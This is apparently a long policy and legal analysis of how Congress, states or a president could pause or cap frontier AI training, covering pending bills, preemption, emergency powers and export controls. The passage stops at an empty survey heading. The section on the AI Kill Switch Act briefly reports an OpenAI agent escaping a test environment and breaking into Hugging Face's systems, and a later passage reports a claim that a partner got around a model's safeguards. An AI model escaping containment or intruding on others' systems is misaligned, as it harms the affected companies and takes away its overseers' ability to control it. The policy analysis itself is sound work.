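The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House text generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold the new department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. This amounts to a temporary compute cap at the level of the EU's reporting threshold. GPT-4's training compute was twice the limit, while DeepSeek-V3's was a third of it and would be legal. Covering fine-tuning closes the post-training loophole, and counting integer operations prevents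 developers from avoiding the cap by using the integer formats that some AI chips support.

The pause has no fixed end date. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required rules, which could take a long time. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and the department took over most of its agencies in March 2003, but those agencies already had staff and rules. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit experts whom AI companies also want to hire. The pause would last longer if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders or Congress refused to fund it, so opponents of AI regulation would have a strong reason to get the department running.

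After the pause, developers would need licences. Companies would submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Some company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets.

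Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would outlaw models that people already use. The objection is based on the bill's six "superintelligence precursor characteristics," defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside a company. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, are the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, which would mean that those models have at least two of the banned traits.

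The sponsors have not really denied this. In their announcement, they present the bill as a way to immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep an existing model by changing it. But a ban on possession could apply to a model's customers as well as its maker, and any system that writes fluent text could easily count as able to deceive people. The objection is mostly right on the wording that Reason quotes, though someone who thinks current models are already too dangerous may see that as a merit of the bill.

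In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win some Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill. Reason notes that the larger bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A narrow bill would need a definition, because AI already does part of the research at every leading company and the law would have to specify how much it may do.

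The sponsors also argue that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

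### A freeze on data centres

Sanders had already proposed a less direct measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. It sets no limit in FLOP. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, names Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as the other sponsor and calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

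The freeze covers any site that runs or develops AI models "at scale". It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20 megawatts can supply about 14,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they would complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven months.

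Existing clusters could keep training, so the freeze would limit growth without stopping any run that today's hardware can handle. To do a larger run, a company would have to train for longer or divert chips from its customers. It could not replace old chips with faster ones if that counts as an upgrade.

To end the freeze, Congress would have to pass laws that require government approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains from AI, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Local communities would also get a veto over each project. Few of these conditions concern dangerous models, and meeting all of them could take many years. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them.

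The Energy Department would enforce the freeze with subpoenas, inspections and conditions on future permits. The bill sets no fines or prison terms. To keep companies from moving abroad, it would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since March.

Local governments have gone further than Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* cites a count of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, of which about 33 were restrictive and passed. Legislators in several states, including New York, have also proposed statewide moratoria. Landes attributes the local votes mainly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. When a town refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it elsewhere, so these measures would slow training only if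 they spread to most places with enough power.

### Powers to suspend or shut down

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a particular company in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other sponsors. It grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo two outside audits a year and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

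Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to audit AI companies. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

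This power covers development as well as release, so it could stop a training run. But the "imminent" requirement would be hard to meet for a run that might produce a dangerous model in six months, which is the kind of risk a compute cap is meant to prevent. The power better fits a model that is already breaking into other systems, or one that a company is about to release without safeguards. The commerce secretary would also have to be willing to use it.

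Anthropic has circulated a weaker version in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only after persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and outside evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part, which it called "not precise enough". Requiring a court's agreement protects companies from a hostile official, but it could delay action by days or weeks in an emergency.

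The AI Kill Switch Act was a response to an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill. It would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down their systems, including by cutting off users. The bill would not limit training, and a shutdown would work only on copies of a model that the developer controls, not on copies made from stolen or published parameters.

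Other bills focus on testing. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up tests before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Senator Josh Hawley's AI Risk Evaluation Act, as summarised by Congress Docket, would have the Energy Department run standardised and classified tests, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violators. The department would also have to propose options for regulating or overseeing advanced AI, which could lead to a stricter bill.

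John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate until January, is revising a bill that he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in November 2023. Senator Ted Cruz has joined them. WLRN cites a Politico report that the drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models could cause. This would make dangerous models more expensive to build, but training would stay legal. The bill matters mainly because Republicans are helping to write it, and any AI law will need Republican votes in the Senate.

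### From committee to signature

A federal bill normally starts in a committee, which can hold a hearing, amend the text and send it to the full chamber, or let it die. The House can then pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 senators must usually vote to end debate before the bill can pass. Both chambers must agree on the same text before it goes to the president. A president's veto stands unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override it. The Senate can pass budget measures with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A ban on training would almost certainly be excluded for that reason.

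The Senate version of the superintelligence bill is still in the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, and the House version is still in the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Both will expire unless they pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

The next Congress will be friendlier to a pause. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach a vote. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licences for new models, so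 he seems likely to veto a pause unless he changes his mind. Many Democrats may not support a pause either, though Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the superintelligence bill, wants one at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1".

The FRONTIER Act was supposed to move sooner. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to fast-track AI bills. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Under Obernolte's plan, Congress could then have recombined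 the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December.

Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, its Republican author, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. A floor vote in December looks very unlikely, given the unsettled text and Obernolte's lack of agreement. Democrats gain from waiting because they will control the committees in January.

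They have not yet agreed which committees those should be. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A separate caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills but cannot send them to the floor.

### Laws already in force

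California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits begin only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

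A developer that does all of this can train a model of any size. The same is true under the EU AI Act, although its threshold is ten times lower than California's. The risk of losing the European market gives companies a strong reason to cooperate, but a company willing to give up its European customers could train whatever it liked elsewhere.

Legislatures in California and New York tried to go further by passing bills that would have forbidden some model releases, though neither bill would have capped training. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also prohibited the deployment of such models, but that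 prohibition was dropped in negotiations between the governor and legislators.

Britain has no equivalent law. Its government wants countries to agree on international principles before it introduces a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and registration for services that could sway public opinion. They exempt research and development of systems not offered to the public, so they place no limit on training compute.

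### Preemption

Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules such as a cap on training compute, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so.

The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have stayed in place. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The ban would cover a state compute cap, because a cap regulates what a developer does before deployment. A state moratorium on data centres would have a better chance of surviving because it regulates land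 and buildings, though a company might argue in court that the moratorium's real aim was to stop AI development.

Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. States could experiment with stronger limits, and more of them may want to now that the November elections have left Democrats with 30 governorships and full control of six more states. A cap in a single state would still have limited effect, because a company can train its model in Texas or Tennessee and sell it everywhere. To do more, a state would have to forbid the sale of models trained above the cap, and companies would surely challenge that as interference with interstate trade.

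Attempts to block state AI laws have repeatedly met bipartisan resistance. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition to the order from governors and members of Congress in both parties.

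### How quickly Congress acts after a shock

Congress has sometimes passed major laws within days of a disaster, though people often argue that it is too slow to restrain AI. Obernolte calls the legislative process "frustratingly slow", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that Congress cannot rush AI legislation.

| Law | Shock | Days from shock to signature |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 7 |
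| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 18 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 |
| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 69 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Bankruptcy of Enron, 2 December 2001 | 240 |
| Homeland Security Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 440 |
| Oil Pollution Act | Exxon Valdez oil spill, 24 March 1989 | 512 |
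| Dodd-Frank Act | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 674 |

The three fastest laws mostly gave the executive branch money or powers it had asked for. Laws that regulated an industry in detail usually took between eight months and two years. Sarbanes-Oxley, which tightened the rules on company accounts, was fairly quick, while Dodd-Frank, which rewrote the rules for banks, took 22 months. The aviation law is an exception, because it passed within ten weeks even though it created a new federal agency and put it in charge of airport security. A bare pause on training could fit on a few pages and might pass that quickly. A licensing system run by a new department looks more like Dodd-Frank or the Homeland Security Act, so it would probably take longer.

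Sarbanes-Oxley also shows the value of having a bill drafted before a crisis. The House had passed its version in April 2002, and a Senate committee had approved another on 18 June. A week later, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, and the president signed the final law 35 days after that. The AI bills now in Congress could provide a ready text after a bad enough incident, even if none has the votes today.

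The table includes only shocks that led to a law, so it cannot show how often Congress acts after a shock. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bill to expand background checks for gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, a majority but six short of the 60 it needed. Presidents also matter, though no law in the table had to overcome a veto. George W. Bush at first opposed creating a Department of Homeland Security and later proposed one himself.

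As of 5 December 2026, 137 days after OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face break-in, Congress has not yet taken as long as it took to pass Sarbanes-Oxley. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow nearly threefold in the time that Sarbanes-Oxley took and about twentyfold in the time that Dodd-Frank took. The EU AI Act took even longer, more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force. Congress could set a cap at any level when it acted, but it could not undo the training of models that developers had finished in the meantime.

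## Whether a president could limit training by executive order

A president could sign an order capping training compute without waiting for Congress to pass a bill, but making companies obey it would be harder. An executive order directs federal officials in how to use powers they already hold. It can bind a private company only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives the president power over what the company is doing.

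The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. No statute allowed the seizure, and the Court ended it within two months. Justice Robert Jackson added, in an opinion that later courts have followed, that presidents have the least power when they act against the wishes of Congress. Congress had earlier decided not to let presidents seize factories in labour disputes. It has neither approved nor rejected a training cap, so a president's power to impose one would fall somewhere in the middle and be uncertain.

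No federal statute mentions a limit on training compute, so a president would have to find the power in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. An article on Just Security, a website about law and national security, argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system for AI models that had no plausible basis in statute. None of the main federal actions since 2023 has capped training compute.

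| Date | Action | Legal basis | Effect on training in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Defense Production Act | Developers had to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, until January 2025 |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | No specific statute | None; developers may offer models for testing |
| 12 June 2026 | Letter to Anthropic | Export control law | No limit, but foreign staff needed a licence to use two models |
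| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on AI chips | Export control law | None; restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Executive Order 14110 used the part of the Act that allows the government to collect information about industry to require developers to report their training runs. That part does not allow the government to forbid training, so a president who wanted to impose a cap would need the Act's allocation power, at 50 U.S.C. § 4511, which covers "materials, services, and facilities".

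Presidents normally use the Act to get more of something. Trump invoked it in June 2026 to raise munitions output (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*) and in October to raise oil output (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The one known threat to use it against a frontier developer was also meant to get more from the company. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a February meeting at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might use the Act to make it supply its Claude models without restrictions. Anthropic had refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

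Allocating a material to one user leaves less for others, and officials have used the Defense Production Act's allocation power to impose restrictions. In October 1950, a few weeks after the Act became law, they banned the construction of new buildings for amusement and recreation to save materials. In April 2020, they used the power to stop companies from exporting scarce masks and gloves without permission. The Commerce Department's regulations also provide for an "allotment", an order that sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that someone may devote to a specific use. An allotment that limited the use of a data centre for frontier training would closely resemble a compute cap.

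A training cap would be harder to justify because its purpose is different. Those earlier limits saved something scarce for a more urgent need, but a cap imposed because large models are dangerous would not free any chips for the armed forces and might just leave the chips idle. The Act also lets the president control the general distribution of a material only if it is scarce and essential to national defence, and only if the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without badly disrupting the civilian market.

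The AI Futures Project lists the Act as a possible way to control the supply of compute. An order reserving half of the frontier developers' chips for defending hospitals and power grids against hackers would fit the Act's text much better than a limit in FLOP, and it would slow training as a side effect. A court might still reject such an order if officials had said publicly that their aim was to slow AI development.

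Even a valid order would have weak penalties. Wilfully breaking one carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run, though executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

The allocation power may also expire soon. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress had moved the deadline from January to 30 September 2026. A draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension. The stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September generally runs until 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), so the power probably has less than a week left unless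 Congress acts again. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the Act for five years but add conditions on using the allocation power.

### Emergency powers after the tariff case

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has stronger language. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can regulate or prohibit many dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. Presidents mostly use the law for sanctions, but Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on nearly every country.

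In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices agreed, on fairly narrow grounds, that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but the government could not point to any law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The statute also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxes would make part of it unconstitutional. The six did not try to define the other limits of the president's power over imports, and they gave prohibiting transactions as an example of what the statute allows. A training cap is a prohibition and raises no revenue, so this part of the decision does little to rule one out.

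Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, a president who claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The three refused to make an exception for emergencies, writing that "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text and thought the doctrine unnecessary. This part of the opinion does not bind lower courts because only three justices joined it. Lower courts must still apply the doctrine because majorities of the Court adopted it in earlier cases, including one in 2022 that stopped a federal agency from forcing a nationwide move away from coal power.

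The three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, have joined major questions decisions before. In this case they wanted an exception for foreign affairs, but that would be little help to a president restricting American companies at home. As many as six justices might therefore demand clear authorisation for a training cap. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, have been more willing to read broad laws generously. In his concurrence, Gorsuch complains that Kagan and Sotomayor would have let federal agencies impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans and halt evictions during the pandemic, and that all three would have let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt. They might be more receptive to a cap on dangerous AI than they were to the tariffs, but their three votes would not be enough to uphold it.

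The statute's foreign requirements are a more basic obstacle. Suppose an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas with only American researchers. Neither the source of the danger nor the owner of the property is foreign. A government lawyer could argue that foreign shareholders have an interest in the property, but this reasoning would bring almost every large American company under the president's emergency powers, and the major questions doctrine exists to prevent such readings. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to another limit, the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" from control under the statute. Whether an AI model qualifies is unsettled.

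A president's emergency powers apply more clearly when the developer is foreign. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, building on an earlier emergency declaration about foreign hackers. A president could probably go further and bar particular foreign customers from renting American chips, because the transaction and the threat would both have a clear foreign element.

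### Export controls and the June withdrawal

Export control law is the only one of these powers that the government has used to take frontier models off the market. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

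According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the government said that a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards and could use the model as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company planned to restore access the next day, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The withdrawal had lasted 19 days.

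The letter cited a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can impose such a licence requirement by private letter, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Such letters are fairly common for chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

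Its main legal weakness was the claim that using a model over the internet is an export. The user receives answers but never gets a copy of the model. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce said that remote use of software is not an export. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

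The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation to copy many of a model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the regulations still let companies share that version with foreigners in the United States. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis, since some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. On that theory, a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

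Export controls are even harder to apply to training inside the United States. An export requires a foreign destination or a foreign recipient, and a team of American citizens and permanent residents working in Texas involves neither. Commerce could bar foreign staff from handling a model's parameters. The legal case for this is simpler than for restricting remote use, because the parameters are the technology itself. Rozenshtein thinks such a ban would make it very difficult for frontier developers to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. It could seriously delay a training run, but a company with enough American staff could still train a model of any size.

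A more promising approach would be to discourage large training runs by making the resulting models harder to sell. Commerce could announce that it would refuse export licences for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers could still train above that amount, but they would lose their foreign customers. They might also lose their American customers for a while, since Anthropic could not separate the two groups in June. This approach would depend on the disputed claim that using a model remotely counts as an export.

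The executive branch already limits foreign developers' access to compute. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used data centres in other countries to train on Nvidia chips without importing them. The licence applies to the chips, which the United States can clearly control as exports, so the government does not have to show that renting them is also an export.

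The rule does not cap training FLOP, but it could have a similar effect. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Chinese companies can still train on domestic chips and on chips they already own.

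### Conditions on federal contracts

A president has more freedom over what the government buys. An order could tell agencies to buy AI only from companies that stay below a compute limit, but any company willing to lose its federal customers could ignore the limit.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) shows how far this power extends. When Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found these measures unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of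 the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

Anthropic did not win every claim. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his presidential powers by telling agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown what constitutional limit he had crossed. Lin also noted that the department was free to choose its suppliers. So a president could probably refuse to buy from companies that train very large models, as long as the policy did not punish them for something they had said.

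The lawful part of this power is weaker than the rest. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The full set of measures, including the boycott, would have cost the company billions of dollars in 2026 alone, according to evidence the government did not rebut. A president might try to use a statute on efficient purchasing to require every federal contractor to obey a compute cap in all its work. President Biden used that statute to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated, but most federal appeals courts that considered the mandate ruled against it.

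### Voluntary rules and pressure

The government's formal policy does not require developers to get permission. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

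The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Development includes training, so Trump has ruled out using this framework for a cap. But this provision does not affect other laws, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic came only ten days after the order.

On 26 June, OpenAI gave in to pressure from the administration, without a formal order, and released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes this pressure. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards a wider one. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the two episodes prove the voluntary programme is really a system of compulsory approval. In August, the administration reportedly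 completed the details of the framework but kept them secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, also consists of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. None of this limits training, though the auditors could later help check whether the companies were obeying a limit.

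People who think a president could act now can point to the speed of these events. The AI Futures Project claims that the government could already require companies to slow frontier development with little setup time, though it concedes that some of its proposals may need Congress. It does not explain the legal basis in detail. The legal basis hardly mattered in June, when Anthropic withdrew its models within hours. Criminal violations of export control law carry up to 20 years in prison, so a company takes a great risk by ignoring an order, even one it thinks is invalid.

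Pressure would probably work less well on training than on sales. The June order stopped Anthropic from selling two models for 19 days, and both sides wanted a quick settlement. A cap lasting a year would threaten a developer's whole business plan and give it a much stronger reason to sue. The cap would also have to cover every frontier developer, because each would be reluctant to stop while a competitor continued. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but officials would need access to a company's data centres to know what it was training. A request to delay one run for a few weeks seems realistic, but an informal cap that held for years does not, especially under a president who opposes mandatory licensing.

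Sceptics add that federal rulemaking often takes a year or more. For example, under Order 14110, the Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a detailed rule on regular reports from developers, and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. However, the laws a president would most likely use have faster procedures. Export control law exempts Commerce from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments. The Defense Production Act normally requires a 30-day comment period, but officials can skip it for temporary rules in urgent cases. The missing legal power is therefore a bigger obstacle than the time needed to write a rule.

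### Court challenges and the next president

A court can suspend an order long before a final judgment. Lin had blocked the measures against Anthropic by late March, about a month after they began, although the full ruling took six months. In 2010, another judge blocked a moratorium on deepwater drilling in less than a month. A company with strong legal arguments would therefore have a good chance of resuming a large training run within weeks.

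An order that is in force only briefly may escape court review. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter on 23 June. It argued that the letter exceeded both the export control and the emergency powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little reason to decide the question. An administration therefore has some room to impose brief pauses even when its legal authority is doubtful.

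Developers would also make free-speech claims. American courts have treated computer source code as protected speech, and they are very hostile to rules that require government permission before publication. A system that examined each model's answers and decided whether the public could see them would face this objection directly. A compute cap is easier to defend because it applies regardless of what the model would say. Developers could reply that modern models need compute just as newspapers need paper and ink, and that the Supreme Court struck down a tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983. That tax fell only on the press, and mostly on a few large papers. A cap with a real safety purpose that applied equally to every developer would have a better chance of surviving a challenge.

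Equal treatment would also help the government defend against claims of retaliation like Anthropic's. But the more companies an order covers, and the more it costs them, the more likely judges are to call it a major question and demand clear authority from Congress. An order against one company would fit more easily into an existing statute, though the company could more easily attack it as a punishment.

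Even if an order survived in court, the next president could revoke it, as Trump did with Order 14110 on the first day of his new term. In May 2025 his administration also announced that it would rescind the export controls on model parameters that the Biden administration had issued in its last weeks. Any cap that Trump imposed would last beyond January 2029 only if his successor kept it, and companies could plan their data centres with that date in mind.

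A new president could end such a cap more easily than Congress could. If the cap relied on a declared emergency, Congress could end the emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president could veto.

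## Surveys and open letters: how much support a pause has

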